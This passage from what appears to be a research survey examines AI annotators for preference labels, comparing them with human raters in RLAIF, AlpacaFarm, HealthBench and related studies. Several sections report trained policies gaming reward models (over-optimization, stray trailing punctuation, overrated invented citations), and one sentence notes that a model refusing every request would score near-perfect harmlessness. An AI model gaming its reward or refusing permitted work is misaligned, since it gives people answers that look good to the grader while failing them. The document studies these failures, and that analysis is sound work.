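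| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, the workers slightly preferred the AI texts. Correct labels raised the human texts' share of preferences by 15 or 16 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues report gains of 26% to 35% relative to the starting share, but their table implies about 30% for persuasion, rather than the 26.1% given in their text. When the labels were swapped, workers preferred the AI texts, now labelled as human, by more than two to one.

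An effect of this size could invalidate a check of an AI annotator. Suppose the annotator picks the human summary 45% of the time without seeing which summary is human and which is AI, while raters who see those source labels pick it 61% of the time. The annotator would seem to favour AI text, although the whole gap came from the raters seeing the labels. The participants were crowd workers, so the experiment doesn't show whether source labels sway experts as much.

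Raters may still be able to tell which text a person wrote when the labels are removed. In Zhu's unlabelled condition, workers also guessed which text was human. They were wrong about half the time for rephrasing and persuasion, as they would be by chance, but only 43% of the time for summaries. A team can add the same question to its own study, but it is better asked after the rater has finished all the choices. Zhu's workers guessed before choosing, which may have made them think about authorship as they chose.

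Raters may also recognise their own work. In *Decoding Clinician Authorial Style*, Zhao, Alili and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to choose between summaries they had written about a year earlier and AI drafts in their style. The test was nominally blind, but some clinicians may have remembered their summaries. Having each clinician judge a colleague's summaries would have avoided this. The team also counted "looks the same" as half a vote for each side, so ten clinicians who saw no difference would give the same 50% result as ten who had strong preferences but were evenly split.

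### Counsellors and panic attacks

In *PanicToCalm*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to help people through panic attacks. GPT-4o played a person having an attack and rated the chatbot's candidate replies for empathy and directiveness. The best and worst replies formed a preference pair. To check these labels, three experts independently chose the more appropriate reply in 50 pairs, shown in random order. The majority's choice matched GPT-4o's in 88% of pairs.

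The experts agreed much less with one another. Their Gwet's AC2, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.415, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.208 to 0.622. If the two positions won about equally often, two experts picked the same reply about 71% of the time, and the panel split two to one on roughly 22 of the 50 pairs. On those pairs, replacing one expert could have reversed the "expert" label.

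The 88% is also imprecise, with an interval of about 76% to 94%, and many of the pairs were probably easy to judge because they paired a top-rated reply with a bottom-rated one. Adding GPT-4o to the panel as a fourth rater left AC2 almost unchanged, at 0.438, which is a better sign for the model. It seems to have agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another.

### Dietitians and psychologists

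Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, found a larger gap between AI and expert judgement. They wrote 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in their own field, with the order randomized, and gave reasons, which the team analyzed. Ten lay people per field did the same task without giving reasons. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, once with a standard prompt and once when told to act as an expert.

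| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and lay people | 76% | 76% |

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's labels match lay people's more often than experts' because lay raters supplied most of the feedback used to train such models. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

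All eight of GPT-4's agreement rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each was calculated from 25 prompts rather than 250 individual judgements. If so, the expert instruction improved agreement by only one prompt in each field, and the 64% has a margin of error of about 19 points. Across both fields, GPT-4 matched lay people on nine more prompts out of 50 than it matched experts, which suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one. The paper reports p < 0.0001 for this difference, roughly what a test would give if it treated the 250 judgements per group as independent. But ten people judging the same 25 prompts provide much less information than 250 independent judgements would.

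Having three experts score each of 83 prompts would have taken the same amount of work as having ten experts score each of 25, and would have cut the margin of error from 19 points to about 10. Once three experts have scored an item, adding a new item usually helps more than adding a fourth expert.

The experts' written reasons are the most useful part of the study. GPT-4 often judged the more detailed answer clearer, while the experts wanted short answers that a client could follow. Psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm someone in distress. One objected to an answer for "taking a couple nonspecific symptoms and telling someone what they likely have". GPT-4's explanations tended to miss harmful advice of this kind and to repeat details from the answers. An annotator that misses only dangerous answers could still have a high agreement rate if such answers are rare.

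### Physicians and HealthBench

HealthBench, a medical benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, uses an AI grader to apply criteria written by physicians. The grader marks each criterion "met" or "not met" instead of choosing between two responses, but the way to check its labels against human judgement is the same.

Most criteria are met, so the usual score for graders is macro-F1, which gives both labels equal weight. For each label:

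F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

For the label "met", TP is the number of criteria the grader correctly marks as met, FP the number it wrongly marks as met, and FN the number it wrongly marks as not met. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". In the data used to check HealthBench's grader, physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A program that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be 0.44.

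*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, had a macro-F1 of 0.709. Agreement between the model and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as agreement among physicians. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians to find out why.

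Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the disagreement rate, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians weren't the cause of the disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good responses and split on borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a case lacked context or had ambiguous wording, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. But these problems with the cases explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer cases would help but wouldn't bring physicians close to full agreement.

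*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer graders on a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. Two physicians independently judged a response to each case, and a group centred on the study's physician co-authors settled their disagreements. Nine AI graders judged the same 997 criteria. Their F1 scores, balanced between the two labels, ranged from 0.795 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.850.

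Individual physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the final, resolved labels, better than all nine AI graders. Physicians scored only 0.756 against one another, which is lower than every AI grader's score against the final labels. But comparing those scores favours the AI, because resolved labels, like majority votes, are easier to match than one colleague's labels.

That second comparison favours the physicians, because their judgements went into the final labels. The two physicians agreed on about 76% of the items that both judged. If each physician's judgement became the final label for about half of the other 24%, each would match the final labels about 88% of the time, however good or bad their judgement was. The average of 0.858 and 0.898 is also about 0.88. A fair test needs another physician whose judgements don't influence the final labels, or a comparison of how well the AI and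 one physician each match the other physician.

The criteria can also be wrong, so even a grader that applies them perfectly can reward bad advice. Hisada and colleagues found that the original HealthBench sometimes contradicted itself, for example by awarding 7 points and deducting 10 for the same advice to stop a medication. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, with criteria for each case and a score that adjusts for length. *Position* (2026) compares HealthBench Professional's 1,135 criteria with clinical guidelines and reports that the guidelines support about 89% of the clinical ones and contradict 28. A language model did most of that comparison, with manual checks.

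### Whose judgement is the standard

Experts and ordinary users can prefer different writing even when both groups judge blind. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) showed this in a preregistered study, one whose hypotheses and analysis plan were published beforehand. Writers with graduate training and three AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. 28 readers with the same graduate training and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing the source.

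For writing quality, the odds ratio was 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers. A ratio above 1 favours AI. These ratios exaggerate the preferences because they divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text, which squares the ordinary odds. Undoing the squaring shows that trained readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. The same conversion fits the probabilities the study published for another condition.

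An AI annotator that preferred the AI excerpts would therefore look badly wrong or roughly right, depending on which group's judgements it was checked against. Pooling the judgements would hide this disagreement, and with 516 general readers and 28 trained ones, the result would depend heavily on how many judgements came from each group.

The trained readers also agreed with one another far more than general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 for quality compared with 0.08. This makes their labels easier to predict, but not necessarily the right standard. General readers' tastes vary so much that one reader's choice barely helps predict another's, though on average they do prefer AI text.

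Prejudice against AI doesn't fully explain the trained readers' choices. When the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, trained readers chose its excerpts for quality 58% of the time and general readers 70%. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. Trained readers liked the prompted excerpts less when the detector scored them as more likely to be AI-written. They may have recognised the excerpts as AI-written or just disliked their clichés, so even this blind test can't fully separate a dislike of AI from a dislike of its style.

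Experts' preferences can also differ from those of the people they serve. In the panic-attack study, three people with counselling backgrounds preferred the specialised chatbot to GPT-4o in 66% of comparisons and GPT-4o in 30%. Three people who had lived with panic or anxiety disorders preferred each in about 42%, and they gave more weight to empathy. The questions differed slightly, since the first group chose the more appropriate response and the second chose the one they would want during an attack. With only three people in each group, the exact percentages mean little.

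For advice on health or diet, it makes sense for experts to judge whether an answer is correct and safe, and for the intended readers to judge whether they understand it and would want it. The developer can then count readers' preferences only for answers that pass the experts' check. For fiction, there may be no reason to give experts a veto unless the product is for them.

### When people prefer the AI's label

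An agreement rate counts an AI's label as an error whenever it differs from the human one. Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested whether that was fair. They had GPT-4 label short texts from three datasets that already had human emotion labels. GPT-4's label differed from the human one on 990 texts. A new group of 59 crowd workers saw both labels for these texts, in random order and without their sources, and chose the one they agreed with more.

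The workers preferred GPT-4's label 62% of the time, and 53 of the 59 preferred it on most of their texts. They rated 24% of the human labels as inaccurate, compared with 15% of GPT-4's. Yet in earlier work that treated the human labels as correct, Niu and colleagues had found that GPT-4 did no better than small models trained on such labels. The small models had an advantage because they could learn the annotators' habits, including their mistakes.

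The 62% covers only the texts on which the two sources disagreed, so it isn't GPT-4's accuracy across all the texts. The workers also often disagreed with each other. When all three workers on a text felt confident about its emotion, they all preferred the same source only 40.5% of the time, compared with about 29% if they had chosen at random with the same overall lean towards GPT-4.

Another problem appears in one of the datasets, which contains people's accounts of times when they felt a particular emotion, such as anger or shame, each labelled with the emotion the person reported. When asked which label reflected the writer's emotion, the workers preferred GPT-4's guess to the writer's own report about 61% of the time. GPT-4 may have been better at naming the emotion a reader would infer from the text, but the writer was much better placed to know what they had felt.

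Hisada and colleagues had a similar result with experts. Most of their Japanese criteria were AI drafts, and physicians reviewed the criteria without knowing where each one came from. The reviewers flagged 5.0% of the AI drafts and 6.7% of the criteria that specialists had rewritten. However, a specialist had already approved every draft, and there were only 45 rewritten criteria, so the difference doesn't show that the AI wrote better criteria.

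### Adjudicating disagreements

When the AI and human labels disagree, a team can ask new experts to decide which is right. These experts only need to see the prompt and the two responses. They shouldn't see either earlier label or the AI's explanation, which might persuade them even if it is wrong. They should have more time than the first panel and be free to look up facts, because a third quick opinion is no more reliable than the first two.

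Suppose the AI annotator and the expert majority agree on 240 of 300 pairs, or 80%. If the experts are always right, the AI is wrong on the other 60. The adjudicators side with the AI on 30 of those 60 and with the first experts on 24, and can't decide on 6. If each undecided pair counts as half for each side, the AI is right on 273 pairs (91%) and the experts on 267 (89%). The difference is too small to show that the AI is better, but there is no longer any sign that it is worse.

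These figures assume that the AI and the experts were right whenever they agreed. To check this, the team can mix a random 48 of the 240 agreed pairs in with the disputed ones. If the adjudicators reject the shared label on 4 of the 48, about 20 of the 240 are probably wrong, and the scores fall to 84% and 82%. Mixing the pairs also stops the adjudicators from assuming that every item is disputed.

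Adjudication works best when a disagreement is about a fact, such as whether people ride alpacas or whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. If the case lacks information, the team should add it and have everyone judge again. If well-informed adjudicators still disagree, there may be no better response. The team can record the split as a soft label, such as 0.6, or leave the pair out of the AI's error count, but it should report how many pairs it left out.

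## What happens to models trained on AI labels

An AI annotator that agrees with people on 85% of pairs can produce a worse model than one that agrees on 80%. This can happen because researchers measure agreement on existing answers, but training shifts the model's answers towards whatever the reward model overrates.

Suppose an AI annotator overrates any answer with an invented citation, and one answer in 200 has this flaw. About one pair in a hundred then contains such an answer, so the annotator's mistake lowers the agreement rate by a percentage point at most, and a check of 200 pairs would probably miss it. If the developer then has the model write 1,024 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest reward, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of them contains an invented citation. If the reward model has learned the annotator's mistake, the user gets that answer.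 Reinforcement learning has much the same effect, but gradually, as it trains the model to write more answers of this kind.

The rate of agreement with human labels can also understate how useful AI labels are for training, because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. To measure how useful they are, researchers have to train one policy on human labels and another on AI labels, then compare the two.

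### RLAIF against RLHF

Lee and colleagues trained both kinds of policy from the smallest PaLM 2 model, one with a reward model trained on human labels and the other with a reward model trained on the largest PaLM 2 model's labels. Human raters then ranked the policies' responses without ties. In the table, "start" is the model before reinforcement learning, and the corrected columns give estimated win rates for responses of equal length.

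| Comparison | Summaries | Corrected | Helpful dialogue | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against start | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against start | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The uncorrected differences between RLAIF and RLHF aren't statistically significant. On these two tasks, AI labels were about as good as human ones. Lee's team also tried a third dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, where neither policy meaningfully beat the starting model after the length correction.

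For harmlessness, raters judged each response on its own. They called 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model, and the ranking stayed the same after the length correction. The AI labels clearly did better here, but the harmless rate doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that refused every request would score close to 100%.

Reward model accuracy on held-out pairs did not predict which policies would do better. The reward model trained on human labels matched new human choices more often than the one trained on AI labels on all three tasks: 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpfulness and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmlessness. But the policies trained with it tied on two tasks and lost on the third.

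Lee and colleagues also trained summary policies on three different sets of AI labels:

| Labels from | Labels matching people | Reward model accuracy | Win rate against start | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, basic prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| Largest model, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% | 63% |
| Smallest model | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

With the largest model as annotator, labels from the detailed prompt matched human judgements slightly more often and produced a better policy. In direct comparisons, raters preferred that policy's summaries 59% of the time. But the reward model trained on those labels was less accurate than the other, so choosing a reward model by accuracy would have meant choosing the one that led to the worse policy.

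The smallest model's labels agreed with human labels about 15 percentage points less often than the largest model's did, but the policy trained on the smallest model's labels still won 68% of comparisons with the starting model. The 67% in the middle row comes from a separate evaluation. The same labelling method scored 71% in the main evaluation, so differences of three or four points between evaluations mean little.

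Position bias may explain why such poor labels worked so well. The smallest model often changed its choice when researchers swapped the order of the two responses, so averaging the two orders would leave many pairs with a label near 0.5. Such a label counts as a mistake half the time when researchers round it to measure agreement, but it has little effect on the reward model.

### Using the annotator's score as the reward

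Lee and colleagues also tried training the policy without a reward model. A reward model learns from the starting model's responses. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those, a problem the paper calls staleness. A developer can periodically collect new labels and train a new reward model, but that's slow. In the alternative they tested, direct RLAIF, the annotator scores each of the policy's responses from 1 to 10, and the probability-weighted score described earlier becomes the reward.

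With the smallest PaLM 2 model as annotator, the direct method won 74% of summary comparisons against the starting model, or 65% after the length correction. Against the policy trained through a reward model on the same annotator's labels, it won 60%, or 56% after the correction. The improvement over that policy could come from avoiding a reward model that goes stale as the policy changes, from skipping the imperfect step of training a reward model to copy the annotator, or from scoring responses one at a time instead of in pairs.

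For helpful dialogue, the same model served as the annotator and the starting policy, and the trained policy still won 66% of comparisons. A model can evidently improve by training on its own labels, presumably because it can identify some good answers that it doesn't reliably write.

Direct RLAIF needs far more annotation. Lee's ordinary training made eight passes over roughly 117,000 Reddit posts. On the same schedule, direct RLAIF needs more than 900,000 scores, while labelling the 92,000 summary pairs in both orders takes 184,000 queries. The annotator also scores the policy's outputs throughout training, so any phrase it overrates is rewarded as soon as the policy produces it.

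### AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm to find out whether a training method developed with simulated annotators would also do well with human ones. Without the random label flips added for training, their panel of 13 simulated annotators matched the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for a person left out of that majority.

The team then ran the whole process twice, once with simulated labels and judges and once with human labels and judges. The table shows each model's win rate against Davinci003, with standard errors of about 1.7 points.

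| Training method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers by reward | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on such best answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Starting model (10,000 example answers) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| More fine-tuning on preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

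The rankings almost match, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but this figure includes models such as GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA 7B, which the team didn't train and which are easy to place at the top or bottom. For the six models in the table, the correlation is 0.94, because the starting model and the one fine-tuned on 52,000 answers swap places. With only six models, that is about as high as the correlation can be without a perfect match. The evidence is good but comes from few models, all built on LLaMA 7B and tested on fairly simple, single-turn instructions.

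A matching ranking doesn't mean the simulated labels produce good models. In comparisons judged by people, the PPO policy trained on the panel's deliberately noisy labels won 43%, less than the starting model's 44%. PPO with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and PPO with human labels won 55%.

Training on GPT-4's labels produced a 6-point improvement, about half the 11 points gained from human labels. The 5-point gap is about two standard errors, so its size is uncertain. The human labels may also have had an advantage, because the same pool of crowd workers seems to have supplied the training labels and judged the results. For instance, those workers tended to prefer longer answers, and a policy trained on their labels could have learned to write longer ones.

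### Over-optimization

Dubois and colleagues also found that as they trained harder using human labels, the policies' win rate rose with the reward model's score at first, then fell while the score kept rising, a pattern called over-optimization. Labels from the 13 noisy annotators produced the same rise and fall. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate didn't fall, and choosing the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than PPO, although people preferred PPO.

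GPT-4 was a good annotator by the usual test of agreement with people. Its labels matched people's about as often as the panel's did, and one of the single prompts the team tried reached 68% agreement. Dubois and colleagues attribute the different training results to GPT-4's consistency. The rate at which one annotation differed from the majority of three others was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy panel and 0.10 for GPT-4. Inconsistent labels make the reward model less accurate, and a policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes. When the team varied the panel's design, the random label flips accounted for most of the over-optimization.

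A second reason GPT-4's curve kept rising is that GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the policies, so its own quirks counted as improvements. When the same annotator does both jobs, random labelling errors still show up because the judge doesn't repeat them, but a systematic bias stays hidden because the judge shares it. GPT-4's curve is therefore weak evidence that the answers were getting better for people.

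Some over-optimization is easy to see. Lee's summary policies, whether trained on human or AI labels, often added stray full stops and spaces at the end. The team suspected that the policies were exploiting the reward model and removed these characters before people judged the summaries. Over-optimization is harder to spot when a policy learns to sound overconfident, and a script can't correct those answers.

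### How much of the gain comes from a weak teacher

In the comparisons so far, preference training starts from a model that has learned from example answers. If those answers were poor, part of the gain from AI labels might come from making up for them. In 2024, Sharma, Keh and colleagues, in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested this with instructions from ShareGPT, a popular dataset whose example answers come from GPT-3.5. They trained several open models in three ways:

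1. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the instructions.
2. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the instructions, then DPO with GPT-4's preference labels on the other 90%.
3. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the instructions, with no preference labels.

GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions. Adding GPT-4's preference labels to the training raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most models. Gains like this had made AI feedback popular. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every model. When the fine-tuning stage before DPO also used GPT-4's answers, its preference labels added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

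To explain this, Sharma and colleagues built a toy problem with 100 possible answers ranked by quality. The strong teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Preference labels can only rank the answers the student produces, so even perfect labels improve the student less than imitating the teacher does. The labels become more useful once the student sometimes writes better answers than the teacher's.

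Using GPT-4 as the judge weakens the experiment, because models trained on GPT-4's answers pick up its style and it may then rate them higher. In the preference leakage experiments described earlier, annotators strongly favoured models trained on their text but only slightly favoured models trained on their labels. Plain fine-tuning could therefore owe part of its success to this bias, and replacing GPT-4 with Claude as both teacher and judge doesn't rule that out. Sharma's team had no human judges, so the size of the effect is unknown.

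Lee's results suggest that AI labels can do more than make up for a weak teacher. The helpful-dialogue experiment with direct rewards used no stronger model, and people still preferred the trained policy. The summary results are more open to Sharma's objection. The starting model had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time. Fine-tuning on summaries from the largest PaLM 2 model might have worked as well, but Lee's team didn't report testing this.

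Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI feedback on instruction-following. People find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an excellent one, so a model can learn things from human preferences that it doesn't learn from human-written examples. For a language model, writing an answer can be cheaper than comparing two, because the comparison prompt has to contain both. A team that plans to pay for AI labels should first try fine-tuning on answers written by the labelling model, if its terms of use allow it.

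### Labels from a very small model

If a strong annotator's labels mostly make up for weak examples, a weak annotator might do almost as well. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tested an annotator with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it on half of a large set of human preferences for helpful and harmless dialogue, then used it to label the other half. They trained larger models on its labels with DPO and, for comparison, trained the same models on the human labels for the same pairs.

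The small model had learned from about 50,000 human labels, so the comparison tests how well a model can extend a set of human labels. A separate large reward model scored the results. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters scored 4.84 when trained on the small model's labels and 4.63 when trained on human ones. Six larger policies also scored slightly higher with the small model's labels. With labels from GPT-4, which worked from a prompt alone, the 1.3-billion-parameter policy scored 4.52. When people labelled only a sixteenth of the data, the scores were still close, at 4.31 and 4.37.

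The small model's labels matched the human ones on 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li used the separate reward model to judge the other 39.4%, and it favoured the small model's choice 44.3% of the time. GPT-4, judging the same pairs, favoured it 46% of the time. By both measures, the human labels were right slightly more often. If the reward model's figure is accurate, the gap is only about 4.5 percentage points across all pairs, which would help explain why the policies came out so similar.

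No people took part in this check. If the reward model overrates the same things as the small model, 44.3% is too high. The disputed pairs were also close. When Tao and Li asked GPT-4 about the same pair ten times, it gave its majority answer 66% of the time on disputed pairs and 84% on the others, so many disputes may have had no right answer.

Another of Tao and Li's results suggests that the comparison isn't very sensitive to labels. They trained a policy only on pairs where the small model's label contradicted the human one, so every label was wrong by the human standard. The policy still scored 4.01, far above the untrained model's score of about 2.2. Most of that gain probably has little to do with preferences, because Tao and Li fine-tune each model on the chosen responses before DPO, and even the less popular response in a pair shows an untrained model how to hold a conversation.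 The wrong labels lowered the score by less than a point, which may help explain why labels from a model with 125 million parameters seem to be good enough.

### Mixing human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues found that simply pooling human and AI labels for summaries was no better than using human labels alone. A reward model trained on both produced a policy that beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and raters liked the two policies about equally. A mixture could still be better than either kind of label alone, since people and models make different mistakes.

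Choosing which pairs people label is more promising. Lester James Miranda and colleagues, who created the MultiPref data, trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mix of human and AI labels. Reward models trained on the mixes it selected performed better than those trained on only human or only AI labels.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the AI's likely mistakes. An AI annotator labels every pair, and a reward model learns from all the labels. For each pair, they then compute the margin:

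margin = r(response the AI chose) − r(response the AI rejected)

A large positive margin means the label fits the overall pattern. A negative margin means the reward model, although trained on this label, still scores the rejected response higher, so the label may be a mistake. If the curve of sorted margins bends sharply at +2, for example, the method keeps labels above +2 and reverses those below −2 without human review. People then check labels from −2 upwards. The corrected labels are used to train a new reward model, and the process repeats.

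Xu and colleagues report that this method matched the quality of full human labelling on human-labelled datasets of dialogue and Reddit summaries, with 6% to 7% of the human effort. At AlpacaFarm's prices, the human labels for 10,000 pairs would cost about $200 instead of $3,000. They also report that policies trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on the full human labels, perhaps because the original labels contain mistakes too.

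The method finds labels that contradict the annotator's general pattern, so it can't easily find a fault in the pattern itself. If an annotator always favours Markdown, the reward model learns to favour it too, and those pairs get large positive margins. Xu's team has people check a sample of such pairs before starting, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data and would reveal only a gross mismatch. Having people also check a few hundred pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset would add little work.

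Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, use human labels to steer AI labelling on a much larger scale. Their annotators could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. These human labels do two jobs. They reveal where the current reward model is wrong, so that the team can collect more pairs of that kind, and they serve as worked examples when a group of language models labels those pairs. The number of similar pairs to collect depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred:

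k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

When the reward model was wrong about a pair, the team collected eight more like it. When it was right with a probability of 0.6, they collected four, and at 0.95 they collected only one. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. The reward models and language models then filtered tens of millions more with no further human work, which left 26 million for training.

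An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained this way averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%, and GPT-4o with a prompt averaged 70.4%. They credit the careful selection of the data as well as its amount, and their tests of separate parts of the method support the view that the human labels helped. The benchmarks don't measure the policies trained with these reward models.

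### How recent open models get their labels

Most companies don't publish how they label preferences, but some open projects do. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. In one, used by UltraFeedback and later by the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, an AI annotator scores or ranks several models' answers, and a rule selects one to prefer and one to reject.

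Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, both from 2025, were trained on preference pairs labelled without an annotator. A large model and a small model from the same family answered each prompt, and the developers presumed the large model's answer was better. The label comes from how the pair was made, as it does when a draft is paired with its human revision. This approach, called delta learning, is based on the assumption that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than how good either one is.

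Melikidze and colleagues wanted the large gaps without depending on one model family. In their system, 30 open models answer each prompt, and a group of small reward models predicts each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction. The system then picks two answers, an AI annotator scores both on UltraFeedback's four aspects, and the system uses the result to update its predictions before the next batch.

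They propose two rules for picking the pair. DRTS makes two sets of random guesses at every answer's quality, within the range that the predictions allow, then pairs the best answer from one set with the worst from the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality. The table shows gains in points over the starting model after training on each rule's pairs. "Four tests" covers maths, following instructions, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI annotator picks the winners.

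| Rule for picking the pair | Answers scored per prompt | Four tests | Without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 4 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 31.8 |
| Large and small Qwen model | 0 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 33.9 |

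The policy trained on pairs from one large and one small Qwen model had the highest average, but a reward model trained on those pairs did poorly. The two new rules worked well for both policies and reward models. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they produced better policies than 60,000 random pairs did. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs. The rules save only on annotation, because all 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

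Three older rules from research on this kind of selection problem did worse than random choice on the four tests. Two of them are designed to find the best answers and often paired two good ones. The annotator then had to make close calls, which it is most likely to get wrong. If a developer mostly gives an AI annotator pairs with an obvious winner, the annotator may therefore be more useful in training than its agreement rate on ordinary pairs suggests.

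Xu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the pairs an annotator finds hard are often the ones that matter most for a specialised task. The two findings are compatible. Clear pairs are probably enough to make a model better in general, but a law firm that wants a model to follow its own drafting conventions needs labels on the points where a general annotator would guess.

### Who should judge the finished model

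GPT-4's curve in AlpacaFarm shows why the annotator that labelled a policy's training data shouldn't also do the final evaluation of that policy. Evaluating on new prompts doesn't help, because the annotator's bias applies to those too.

Several of these studies also used AI models instead of people to evaluate the trained models. Sharma's team deliberately used the same model as annotator and judge to give the preference labels the best possible chance, which makes it more striking that the labels added so little. Tao and Li relied on a reward model and GPT-4. Half of the average gain from DRTS comes from AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge. Only Lee's and Dubois's teams had people compare the trained models, so their results are the best evidence that AI labels can produce models that people prefer.

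Lee's team sensibly used a language model and a quick manual inspection to choose which saved version of each policy to keep, and left the final comparison to human raters. If a team can't afford human raters for every version, a model from another family can do the routine checks, as long as it didn't supply the labels or the example answers. That model may still share some biases with the annotator, so people need to judge at least a few versions from different points in training. At AlpacaFarm's price of $242 per model, judging three versions would cost $726. If the later of two versions has a lower win rate with human raters but a higher one with the annotator, the developer should go back to the earlier version.

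## What AI feedback cannot supply as a substitute for human oversight

Developers use human labels both to predict what people would choose and to decide what a model ought to do. An AI annotator can often take over the prediction, but people still have to choose the criteria, decide whose preferences count and take responsibility for the result, including when the model gives dangerous advice.

Replacing paid raters with GPT-4 leaves most decisions with the developer, who was already making them. The crowd workers who labelled pairs for AlpacaFarm didn't run the project, and nobody would hold them responsible for a chatbot trained on their choices. But human raters can notice that a criterion makes no sense, as the participants in Shankar's study did, and a developer who uses only AI labels loses that warning.

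*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports on three models that took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Another model graded their answers, and its marks differed substantially from the human assessments. One judge accepted AI for "the mechanical work" but said that it must never "decide for us". A better grader could fix the marks, but the judge's objection to AI making decisions would apply even if the grader were perfect.

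### Questions the annotator can't answer

An AI annotator judges answers poorly when it can't answer the question itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues measured this in *No Free Labels* (2025), using 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and 160 new ones on business and finance. Six models answered every question, and three analysts marked each answer against a correct reference. The team then made 604 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and asked five of the models to pick the correct answer in each pair.

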